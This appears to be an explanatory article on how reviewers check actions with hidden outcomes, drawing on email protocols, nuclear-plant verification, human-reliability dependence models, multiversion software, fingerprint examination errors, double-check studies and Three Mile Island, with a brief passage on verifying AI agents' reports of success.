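# How people check actions whose outcomes they cannot observe

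## What it means to check an action whose outcome is hidden

People often have to confirm that an action had its intended result when they cannot see the result. A nurse may have to confirm a dose that a colleague has already injected, or an engineer may have to confirm that a motor has shut a valve inside sealed pipework. Increasingly, people also have to check the work of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or using a website, and then report that they have finished. The person who checks, called the *reviewer*, has to judge from indirect signs, and several reviewers can all trust the same misleading sign.

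Sending an email is a small example of the difficulty. Sending has four parts, although people usually speak of it as one event. The *command* is the sender pressing "send". The *action* is the software passing the message to a mail server, which may pass it on to others. The *outcome* is the result the sender wanted, which is that the recipient has the message or perhaps has read it. The *record* is the copy in the "Sent" folder, which would look the same if the message had been lost on the way.

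In *SMTP*, the specification of the protocol that servers use to pass mail along, Klensin (2008) defines the reply "250 OK" to mean only that the server has taken responsibility for delivering the message or relaying it. Delivery can still fail afterwards, for instance because a relaying server has no direct access to the system that makes the final delivery. The sender should then receive a separate notice of the failure, but Klensin concedes that operators may in practice drop suspect mail without telling the sender, while calling this extremely dangerous. A sender who has received "250 OK" and no failure notice therefore still cannot be sure that the message arrived.

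Senders can ask for receipts from further along the route. Moore and Vaudreuil (2003), in *An Extensible Message Format for Delivery Status Notifications*, define a "delivered" notice, which confirms that a message arrived at the recipient's address. They state that it does not show that anyone has read the message. A "displayed" receipt comes from the recipient's own mail program, but Hansen and Melnikov (2017), in *Message Disposition Notification*, warn that there is still no guarantee that the recipient read or understood the content. Moore and Vaudreuil also point out that a sender may get a failure notice for a message that the recipient already has. This can happen if the connection drops after a server has accepted the message but before the sending program sees the reply. The program then sends the message again, and one copy may get through while the other fails.

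The outcome a sender wants determines how far along this chain she needs to check. If she only has to show that she posted a notice before a deadline, the server's reply may be enough. If she is warning a colleague to stay away from a dangerous machine, she needs to know that he understood, and no email receipt can show that. A reply from him that repeats the warning in his own words would be much better evidence.

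### Why outcomes stay hidden

An action's outcome can be hidden for four main reasons, which often combine. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) has good industrial examples of each. The department wrote the guide for the contractors who run its nuclear and other facilities, and has since archived it.

Often the outcome is out of sight. Workers who bolt a cover onto a piece of equipment may have to tighten the bolts to a set torque and in a set order to avoid damaging it. Someone who inspects the finished cover may have no way to tell whether they did.

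An outcome may also be hidden because it comes later. Before starting a reactor, staff calculate where the control rods should be when the chain reaction becomes self-sustaining. The guide mentions at least two incidents in which nobody noticed an error in this calculation until operators found the discrepancy during startup and shut the reactor down.

In other cases nobody can inspect the outcome without undoing the work. Some valves have to stay partly open, and the usual way to set one is to close it fully and then open it a specified number of turns. A reviewer who repeats this procedure erases the setting he meant to check.

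Finally, inspection can be too dangerous or not worth the effort. The guide allows a facility to waive the hands-on check when it would significantly expose the reviewer to radiation or hazardous material, provided the facility finds a substitute, such as pressure readings or a reliable remote indicator. It also accepts that some errors do too little harm to justify checking for them.

The remedy depends on why the outcome is hidden. If the outcome comes later, waiting may be enough, provided it is safe. If it is out of sight, an engineer may be able to fit an instrument to detect it. If inspecting the work would undo it, someone has to mark the setting in advance (the guide suggests scribing lines on the valve's stem) or watch the first person do the job.

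### Proxies, direct sensors and what reviewers share

When the outcome is hidden, the reviewer infers it from a *proxy*, an indirect sign such as a lamp, a signature, a log or a passed test. A *direct sensor* is an instrument that responds to the outcome itself rather than to the command or the actor's report. Suppose a lamp in a guard's hut is meant to show that an automatic gate is shut. If the lamp is wired to the "close" button, it lights whenever someone presses the button, whether or not the gate moves. If it is wired to a contact that the gate touches only when it reaches the post, it lights when the gate is shut. The guard can't tell which way the lamp is wired by looking at it.

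A direct sensor can still fail, because directness concerns only what a reading depends on when everything works. The U.S. Department of Energy warns that faults in the sensor, signal transmission or display can make position lights wrong, and that some of these faults have gone unnoticed for a significant time.

Two more terms describe how reviewers come to make the same mistake. A *shared cue* is a sign that several reviewers rely on, so if it misleads one, it misleads them all. A *shared assumption* is a belief that both the actor and the reviewer hold and that neither thinks to test. In the email example, two colleagues who both look in the "Sent" folder have a shared cue. If both also believe that the address in the office directory is current, they have a shared assumption. They can't test it with a "delivered" notice, because the message may well have arrived at the old address. Shared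 assumptions are probably harder to find than shared cues, because people can at least point to a cue.

The same distinctions apply to AI agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, counts an agent's success as verifiable only if people can check it against evidence other than the model's own account. Zhu and Cai note that an agent may call the correct software tool in the correct way, which concerns command and action, without reaching the final state its user wanted. They recommend comparing the state of the system with the objective, not just asking the same model whether it believes it succeeded.

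### How much a sign is worth

A proxy for a hidden outcome is useful only if it is *diagnostic*, meaning that it would look different had the action failed. The U.S. Department of Energy gives an example from electrical work, where voltage on a circuit proves that a particular supply breaker is closed only if no other source could be feeding the circuit. If there is a second source, the voltage is present whether or not the breaker is closed, and measuring it more carefully does not help. Similarly, running a pump in a closed loop shows that it produces pressure, but the reading would be the same if the valves on the main flow path were in the wrong position. Sending full flow through the whole system can show that the valves are positioned correctly, because a wrongly positioned valve would change the result.

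How useful a sign is therefore depends on how often it appears after a success and how often it appears after a failure. People tend to ask only about success, such as whether the lamp lights when the gate is shut. Some invented figures show why they need to ask about failure too.

Suppose that 90% of actions succeed, and that a sign appears after 99% of successes and 80% of failures. Out of 1,000 actions, 900 succeed and 891 of those show the sign, while 100 fail and 80 of those show it. A reviewer who sees the sign is looking at one of 971 cases, of which 891 are successes, so her confidence that the action succeeded should rise from 90% to about 92%. If the sign appeared after only 2% of failures, she would be looking at one of 893 cases, of which 891 are successes, and her confidence should rise to about 99.8%.

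| | Weak sign (appears after 80% of failures) | Strong sign (appears after 2% of failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Successes showing the sign | 891 of 900 | 891 of 900 |
| Failures showing the sign | 80 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Confidence in success if the sign appears | about 92% | about 99.8% |
| Confidence in success if the sign is missing | about 31% | about 8% |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in the form of odds:

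odds of success after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of successes that show it ÷ share of failures that show it)

Before either sign appears, the odds of success are 9 to 1. The weak sign multiplies those odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.24, and the strong sign multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.02, or 49.5. A sign that appears equally often after success and failure leaves the odds unchanged, even if it looks official.

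The bottom row of the table shows that even the weak sign is informative when it is missing, and a reviewer who finds it missing should be seriously worried. Its presence cannot reassure the reviewer, because it also appears in 80 of every 100 failures. Experience is a poor way to learn this, since someone who trusts the sign every time it appears will be right in 92 cases out of 100 and can easily conclude that the sign is reliable.

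If a second reviewer reads the same weak sign, confidence stays at about 92%. Given that the lamp was lit for the first reviewer, it will be lit for the second whether the action succeeded or failed, so the second reading multiplies the odds by almost exactly 1. It guards only against the first reviewer having misread the lamp. If the second reviewer instead finds the strong sign, and the two signs err for unrelated reasons, confidence rises to about 99.8%, almost entirely because of the new evidence rather than the extra person.

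### Independent and primed checks

A reviewer makes an *independent check* without knowing the first person's result and, where possible, from different evidence. She makes a *primed check* after learning what the first person found or did.

A U.S. Department of Energy guide illustrates the danger of priming with a reviewer who watches an operator read the procedure, check the label, work the component and tick the item off. She might naturally assume that he did it correctly. But he may have misread the procedure or the label, or be standing at the wrong piece of equipment, and she could miss the error because she has followed him through each step. The guide recommends separating the two people by time and distance, so that the reviewer comes later, alone, and works through the procedure and the labels herself.

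Separating the reviewers satisfies only half of the definition. Two reviewers may visit on different days, never speak, and still read the same lamp. The guide partly addresses the other half by recommending more than one kind of indication wherever possible. After the control rod errors, the department required two independent calculations before each startup. If a computer program does the calculation, two people must each determine the inputs independently, because running the program twice on the same inputs would repeat any mistake in them.

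Its case for a second person rests on the claim that two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. That claim is reasonable, but it depends mostly on the operators being independent, and it doesn't establish how often real reviewers miss the same error.

Hidden outcomes also make independence harder to get. A reviewer who arrives later can learn nothing useful by inspecting the bolted cover, or the partly open valve if nobody has marked its stem. The guide's method for such cases is concurrent dual verification, in which the reviewer watches the work as it happens. To limit the priming, both people identify the component separately before agreeing on what to do to it. The reviewer sees evidence that would otherwise disappear, but she is less independent of the person she is checking.

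### Automation bias

Priming can come from a machine as well as from a colleague. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what a machine indicates without seeking other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, gives a formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not detect it, and commission errors, in which they follow a machine's advice when they should not.

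Reviewers are often right to give weight to a machine's output, because it may be strong evidence. It becomes a problem when a reviewer stops looking for anything else, because the output is then her only evidence, and everyone else who reads it shares the same cue.

Researchers first described the bias in aviation, but one of the clearest measurements comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience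 reduced the effect but did not remove it. The product did not exist and the experimenters chose its error rate, so the figures show how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how often radiologists make mistakes at work. In a study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians also accepted a real machine's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases.

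Automation complacency is a related idea. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people using imperfect decision aids are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks to do, and at the end of a shift. Automation bias itself is reportedly strongest when the system indicates that a case is normal. Anyone who reads an automated message that a task went well is in a similar position.

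## Why two reviewers miss the same error

Suppose that each of two reviewers, working alone, misses 10% of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, the first lets 100 through. If the second misses 10% of those, only 10 get past both. A third reviewer who also missed 10% of what remained would leave 1. An organisation that adds a second signature to a procedure usually hopes for a reduction like this.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer will catch 90% of the 100 errors her colleague missed, because she catches 90% of errors when she works alone. She will usually catch fewer, because whatever led him to miss them is likely to affect her too. *Dependence* is how much more likely one person is to miss an error if the previous person missed it. If dependence is strong, she may catch only a few of the 100.

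### Putting a number on dependence

Engineers who estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear plants need a figure for dependence because they have to work out how often a mistake will get past the checks meant to catch it. Swain and Guttmann (1980) give formulas for dependence in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which they wrote for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The formulas are part of their Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

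An analyst starts with N, the probability that the second person errs when working alone, and chooses one of five levels of dependence. The formula for that level gives the probability that the second person errs if the first person has erred. In the table below, N is 0.1 and the first person also misses 10% of errors.

| Level of dependence | Second person's miss rate once the first has missed | Value when N = 0.1 | Errors that both miss, out of 1,000 |
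|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | about 15 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.229 | about 23 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Each of the three middle formulas raises the miss rate from N by a fixed fraction of the distance to 1: a twentieth for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and a half for high. A second reviewer's own skill therefore matters little once dependence is high. If she improves until she misses only 1% of errors when alone, she still misses just over half of the errors the first person missed, and joint misses fall only from 55 to about 51 in 1,000. If her skill stays the same and dependence falls from high to low, joint misses drop to about 15 in 1,000.

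Swain and Guttmann consider zero dependence between a worker and the person who checks him "most unusual". They advise analysts to assume more dependence when two actions are close together in time or space, and when the people involved are alike in training, status and responsibility. They tell analysts who can't decide between two levels to pick the higher one, but admit they have no other set rules for telling the middle levels apart.

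Swain and Guttmann's best illustration is a man who checks his own tax return. If he adds up a column of figures from top to bottom twice, the dependence between the two checks is high. If he adds from bottom to top the second time, dependence is low but not zero, because he may again read a badly written 3 as an 8. If he waits a day and starts again, the two sets of arithmetic are essentially independent. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, he will probably read it the same way on both days, and Swain and Guttmann rate the dependence for that error as high or complete. The second day's check can therefore be independent for errors in arithmetic but almost useless for catching a misread instruction.

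Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who calibrates three instruments with one set of test equipment. If he had an independent 1% chance of getting each instrument wrong, he would get all three wrong once in a million times. However, he also has a 1% chance of setting up the test equipment incorrectly, which would make every instrument appear to need adjusting. Swain and Guttmann judge that he would adjust the first without suspicion, but that in 90% of cases he would become suspicious when the second also seemed to need adjusting. His chance of getting all three wrong is therefore 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher than the independent figure. The test equipment is a shared cue, and he can catch the error only because it is unusual for two instruments in a row to need adjusting.

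These figures rest heavily on judgement. Swain and Guttmann tried other ways of spacing the levels and rejected them because the results looked wrong. A logarithmic scale made joint errors implausibly rare, while a scale that put low dependence at about 0.25 made too big a jump from zero. They called their chosen values interim, doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem, and told analysts to use real data wherever it existed. Their chapter is also mainly about successive tasks by one person, so applying it to two reviewers is an extrapolation. The formulas can show how much dependence could matter, but they don't measure how much there is.

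Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, still describe the models as relying on relatively sparse experience. They discuss the NRC's suggestion that analysts should not normally put the combined probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence below about 1 in 100,000. Below that level it is hard to rule out some overlooked common cause, such as an operator having a heart attack. They object that many analysts treat this as an absolute limit, when the NRC may only have meant it as a prompt to look for missed dependence between errors. A minimum value also gives a plant no information about how to improve.

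Their list of causes is more useful for that purpose. A crew may share a mistaken picture of the plant's state and so dismiss readings that contradict it. They may also fail to recognise a single cue that calls for several different responses. The crew shares an assumption in the first case and a cue in the second, and adding more people need not fix either problem.

Under newer NRC guidance, analysts explain dependence before they put a number on it. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) describe a method in which the analyst first looks for relationships between two failures, such as shared staff, location or procedures, or little time between them. Unless the analyst concludes that the failures are independent or that the first makes the second certain, the next step is to ask how the first failure changed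 the conditions for the second person, for example by leaving her less time or too few tools.

The analyst can then make a rough estimate by giving each of these effects a low, medium or high probability and combining them with the second person's ordinary error rate. For a more detailed estimate, the analyst recalculates that error rate under the worse conditions. Both methods show what raises the error rate, so the plant can address it. The analyst still has to judge which effects apply, and the document is a research letter without the force of regulatory guidance. Its central question also suits a crew handling an emergency better than two reviewers in separate rooms. If the reviewers never communicate, the first one's miss doesn't affect the second, but both may still miss the same error because it is hard to see.

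### Some errors are hard for everyone

The clearest account of why two reviewers miss the same error comes from software. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make computers safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result. If the programs failed independently, a majority would almost never be wrong at once. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why working separately does not guarantee independent failures. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and every team's program tends to fail on the hard ones.

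Their model carries over directly to reviewers. Each error has a difficulty, which is the probability that a reviewer picked at random from some pool would miss it. Two reviewers from that pool work without any contact, so for any particular error the chance that both miss it is its difficulty squared. Averaging over all errors gives:

joint miss rate = (average miss rate)² + variance of the difficulty

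The variance measures how much errors differ in how hard they are to catch. If all errors were equally hard to catch, the variance would be zero and the joint miss rate would be the square of one reviewer's average miss rate. Any variation in difficulty raises the joint miss rate above that.

Suppose that out of 1,000 errors, 900 are easy to catch and 100 are hard. Reviewers miss the easy errors 2% of the time and the hard ones 82% of the time.

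| | 900 easy errors | 100 hard errors | All 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer misses | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Both reviewers miss | 0.4 | 67.2 | about 68 |

Each reviewer misses 10% of errors overall, but both miss the same error 6.8% of the time, nearly seven times the 1% expected if their misses were independent. In the formula, the squared average contributes 0.01 and the variance 0.0576. Once the first reviewer has missed an error, the second has a 68% chance of missing it too. That is higher than the THERP figure for high dependence, even though neither reviewer influenced the other.

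Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps. A third would reduce the errors they all miss only from 68 to 55 in 1,000, whereas three independent reviewers would all miss only 1. Almost all the remaining errors are hard ones, and each new reviewer has only an 18% chance of catching any given one.

Hidden outcomes can make reviewers miss exactly the same errors. If a guard's lamp shows only that the button was pressed, everyone who relies on the lamp will miss a gate that fails to close. In the worst case, 10% of errors are hidden in this way and reviewers catch all the others. Each reviewer then misses the same 10%, and adding more reviewers doesn't reduce it.

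You can't tell from reviewers' average miss rates how often both will miss the same error. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors could jointly miss 1% or 10% of all errors, depending on how much harder some errors are to catch than others.

### The experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether people who work separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs.

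Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with high statistical confidence.

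Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the voting technique, and his colleagues at UCLA criticised the experiment. They thought that the problem was too small, that the development process was too loose, and that testing in a properly run project would have removed nearly all of the faults. In a 1990 reply, Knight and Leveson said they had set out to test one assumption, on which predictions of very high reliability depended, and had never claimed that the technique was useless.

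The criticism is fair about the size of the effect. Student programs that have passed 200 tests are a poor guide to how often professionally developed programs in an aircraft would fail together. But the criticism is a weaker defence of the assumption that programs fail independently, because better testing would remove the easy faults first and could well leave the ones that everybody finds hard.

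In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson examined why separately written programs failed on the same inputs. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs because those inputs involved awkward geometric cases. Two people can therefore make errors on the same difficult case even if they reason about it differently.

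### Choosing a reviewer who finds different things hard

If the trouble is that reviewers find the same errors hard, one remedy is to choose a second reviewer who finds different errors hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to two deliberately different methods, A and B. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance:

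joint miss rate = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance of the two difficulties

In this model, two reviewers who use the same method can at best do as well as independent reviewers, because a variance can't be negative. Reviewers who use two different methods, A and B, can do better than that, because the covariance can be negative if B tends to be good at catching the errors that A is bad at catching.

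The first reviewer from the example above misses 82% of hard errors and 2% of the rest. We can pair her with each of four possible colleagues.

| Second reviewer | Misses when alone | Errors that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the same method | 10% | about 68 |
| Misses every kind of error 30% of the time | 30% | 30 |
| Misses every kind of error 10% of the time | 10% | 10 |
| Has her own set of hard errors, all of them easy for the first reviewer | 10% | about 4 |

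The second row is perhaps the most useful in practice. A colleague who makes three times as many mistakes as the first reviewer, but unrelated ones, is a better second reviewer than a colleague who is as skilled as the first and works the same way. An organisation that always picks its most accurate people for the second check could end up with a worse pair.

Littlewood and Miller's result doesn't show which methods tend to miss different errors. Two reviewers with different job titles or different software may still depend on the same sensor. The safest choice is a second method whose evidence has a different physical cause, such as measuring the flow through a pipe after someone else has read the valve's position lamp. Even then, knowing the covariance requires data on which errors each method misses, and few organisations collect it.

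### When the second reviewer knows the first answer

Reviewers can also reach the same wrong conclusion because one has told the other what it is. The best-known case involves a fingerprint from the Madrid commuter train bombings of March 2004, which killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found the print on a bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI, whose database search returned 20 possible matches. One was the print of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had nothing to do with the attack.

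An FBI examiner decided that the print was Mayfield's. A second examiner checked the comparison and agreed, as did the head of the unit. In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its conclusion. Its agents arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed fingerprint expert for the defence then agreed with the FBI. On the same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification a few days later and apologised.

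Four trained people had made the same mistake, and each of the last three had known the previous examiner's conclusion. Their agreement probably provided little more evidence than one examiner's conclusion would have. The U.S. Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General (2006) criticised this way of verifying in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*. It also found that examiners had reasoned backwards, beginning to find details in the blurred print from Madrid after seeing them clearly in Mayfield's.

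Knowing the first examiner's answer was only part of the problem. The inspector general also found that the two prints were unusually similar, so a second examiner who didn't know the answer might have been fooled too. Reviewers who know a colleague's answer can also still disagree with it, as the Spanish examiners did when they rejected the FBI's conclusion. The case shows that verification can fail badly when the reviewer has been primed, but we can't tell from it how much of the failure came from the priming.

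Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) isolated the effect of information more directly in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*. They gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in real casework about five years earlier. A colleague told each examiner that the pair came from the Mayfield case, which implied that the prints did not match. Three examiners now said that the prints came from different people, one could not decide, and one repeated the original conclusion. The sample was tiny and the suggestion was very strong, but the prints and the examiners were the same as before, so the difficulty of the prints can't explain the change.

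A *blind* second examination, in which the reviewer does not know the first conclusion, removes this influence. The FBI has supported several studies that help estimate what such an examination would catch. In the first, *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints without seeing anyone else's answers. They wrongly declared a match 0.1% of the time when the prints came from different people, and wrongly ruled one out 7.5% of the time when the prints came from the same person.

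Examiners in the study made six false matches, and no two examiners made the same one. A blind second examiner would therefore have caught all six, as well as most of the wrong exclusions. But six errors are too few to show that two examiners never make the same false match. Pairs as similar as the Madrid print and Mayfield's are rare, and the difficulty model predicts that several people will make the same error on them. The examiners also knew they were taking a test.

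A follow-up by the same group, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), retested 72 of the examiners about seven months later. Among the errors they were retested on, they repeated none of the four false matches but 30% of the wrong exclusions. They had presumably forgotten their earlier answers, so knowing the earlier conclusion can't explain the repeated errors. Some prints were simply hard for those examiners, and blinding a second reviewer to the first one's conclusion doesn't prevent both from making the same error for that reason.

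The newest of these studies, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons From Searches of an Automated Fingerprint Identification System* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), tested 156 examiners on prints found through database searches, as Mayfield's was. Such a search picks the closest lookalikes from millions of prints, which could make false matches more likely. They were still rare, at about 0.2% of comparisons between different people's prints, while wrong exclusions were about 4% of comparisons between prints from the same person. A single examiner made most of the false matches. A blind second examiner is well placed to catch errors like these, because they come more from one examiner's habits than from the prints.

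Hiding the first examiner's notes is not enough to blind the reviewer. If a laboratory sends only its matches for a second examination, the reviewer can guess the first conclusion because she was given the case. The laboratory also has to send cases where the first examiner found no match, which takes time. Hospitals face a related problem when one nurse checks another's dose.

### When the second reviewer tries less hard

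Reviewers may also try less hard when they share a task than when they work alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. According to research reviewed in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), social loafing is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when one person's work merely duplicates another's. All three conditions often apply to a second reviewer at the same time.

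In 2022 Cymek and Manzey tested this with sequential double checks, in which one person finishes before the next begins. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant and did three tasks at once, including checking the quality of the products. Some checked quality alone, and others as the first or second member of a pair. In one experiment the second person could not see the first one's ratings, and neither member of the pair checked less than people working alone.

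In the other experiment, the second reviewers saw ratings from a partner who was almost always right. They checked less as the session went on, and they were more likely than people working alone to miss a defect that their partner had missed. They did not put the effort they saved into the other tasks. Pairs still found more defects than people working alone, so the second check was worth having, but they lost some of its benefit.

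Cymek then tried a search task closer to how radiologists read mammograms, with nothing else to do at the same time. Participants searched grainy images for a hidden letter E, which they had to distinguish from an F. Only 10% of the 320 images contained a target, because people are especially likely to miss things they rarely find. The images started out blurred, and participants sharpened them by moving a small window over them with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each image they inspected and for how long.

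In Cymek's first experiment, with 60 people in the analysis, the second inspector again could not see the first one's marks. She found no sign of reduced effort in either position. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, which Cymek points out is slightly better than two independent solo inspectors would manage. However, the pair members also happened to find more individually than the solo inspectors, about 50% and 46%. Two independent people with those rates would find about 73%, so the pair members' results were at most slightly dependent.

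In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine targets for the second inspector to find unaided.

| | Working alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search time per image | 7.6 seconds | 8.9 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
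| Targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| False alarms over the whole session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Second inspectors searched for significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone, the comparison that defines social loafing. The gap between first and second inspectors may be as much because first inspectors took extra care, knowing that someone would see their marks, as because second inspectors took less. The differences in targets found were small enough to be due to chance. Pairs found 67% of the final nine targets, compared with 36% for people working alone.

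The marked reduction in effort seen in the chemical plant experiment did not reappear. Cymek suggests that people may rely more on a partner when they have several tasks at once, although the experiments also differed in other ways. She chose group sizes to detect large differences, so a modest loss of effort could have gone unnoticed.

*Lean back or lean in?* (2023) replaced the human partner with a robot in a related experiment. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for defects such as scratches and soldering faults. About half worked alone, while the rest received boards on which an industrial robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were correct until the last quarter, when it missed five defects. On average, students working alone found 4.2 of these five, and those working after the robot found 3.3.

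The miss rate was 16% for people working alone and 34% for people who followed a robot that had missed the defect. Both groups looked at the same five defects, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. Starting from the 16% rate, the THERP formulas would give 28% for moderate dependence and 58% for high dependence. One experiment with five defects can't validate the formulas, but the measured effect is a plausible size.

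Like the other students, those who followed the robot inspected almost the entire surface of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high. The researchers suspect that they kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed. If so, a supervisor cannot tell whether a reviewer paid attention by checking that she opened every page and spent long enough on it.

Whether a second reviewer misses an error may depend mostly on how reliable the first reviewer seems. Cymek describes an earlier study of people checking documents, in which second reviewers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague, but not after a less reliable one. In another study, second inspectors who expected an expert partner found as many flaws as those with no such expectation, probably because the supposed expert had visibly missed a third of them. Spending less time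 on work that is nearly always right is sensible, but the few errors that a very good first reviewer leaves behind are likely to be hard to find, and they need more attention than usual.

People who monitor a machine with a partner seem more likely to miss its failures. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) found in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* that they cross-checked the machine less than people who were solely responsible for it. In a later experiment, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job found 25% fewer of the machine's failures than people working alone, and partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, each monitored about as well as a person working alone, and the two together did better than one.

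Giving such feedback requires knowing which errors each reviewer missed, and when outcomes are hidden, perhaps nobody knows. Airports partly solve this problem with software that inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. The main purpose is to keep screeners from getting used to finding nothing, but because the airport knows where the fake weapons are, it can also see which screeners missed them.

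## Valve positions in nuclear power plants

American nuclear plants have had to double-check important valves since the early 1980s. The requirement came out of an accident in which operators believed an open valve was shut and did not know for the first eight minutes that two other valves were closed.

### Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam, as designed. The reactor then shut down automatically and the pressure fell. The relief valve should have closed at that point, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

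The control room had a lamp for this valve. The lamp was lit while the control system was signalling the valve to open, and it went out when that signal stopped, whether or not the valve moved. The operators saw it go out and concluded that the valve had closed.

Other instruments gave better evidence, but the operators discounted or overlooked it. The pipe downstream of the valve was at about 140°C, far hotter than it should have been with the valve shut. However, that valve or one near it had been leaking for weeks, so the operators were used to the pipe being hot and attributed the reading to the leak.

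Steam from the valve flowed into a drain tank, where pressure rose until a safety disc burst about 15 minutes into the accident. The tank's gauges were on the back of the control panels, where operators at their normal positions could not see them. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, so the operators also had many other things to look at.

The operators' most damaging mistake was trusting the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so they judged it from the pressurizer level. That normally works, but with a valve open at the top of the pressurizer, water rose into the tank while the core was running short. The operators saw a high level and had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing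 the lost water. The falling pressure should have made them doubt that the reactor had too much water, but the whole crew assumed that a full pressurizer meant a full reactor.

A supervisor who arrived later that morning suspected the relief valve, partly because of the temperature in the pipe. At about 6:20 a.m. the operators closed a backup valve in the same line, which stopped the leak. The supervisor probably benefited from not having spent two hours working from the crew's first interpretation, but he also saw the plant at a later stage, when more had visibly gone wrong.

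The other two valves were in the emergency feedwater system, which should have taken over when the main pumps stopped. Its pumps started, but the two closed valves kept water from reaching the steam generators until an operator noticed them eight minutes later. The presidential commission that investigated the accident could not establish why the valves were closed. Workers may have failed to reopen them after a test two days earlier, or someone may have closed them by mistake afterwards. The commission judged that the eight-minute delay had no significant effect on the outcome, although it distracted the operators.

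Unlike the relief valve's lamp, the lamps for the feedwater valves correctly showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one lamp, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. The relief valve needed a better sensor, because having more people check its lamp would not have revealed the valve's position. A second person checking the feedwater lamps, or the valves themselves, could well have found the error before the accident.

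### The rules that followed

In November 1980 the NRC published NUREG-0737, its plan for improving safety after the accident. Item I.C.6 required plants to verify that workers had correctly taken equipment out of service for maintenance or testing, and had correctly put it back. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-51* (1984) quotes the main provisions. A second qualified person should check measures such as hanging warning tags, except where checking would involve significant radiation exposure. When safety equipment returns to service, a second qualified operator should verify that its parts are in the right positions.

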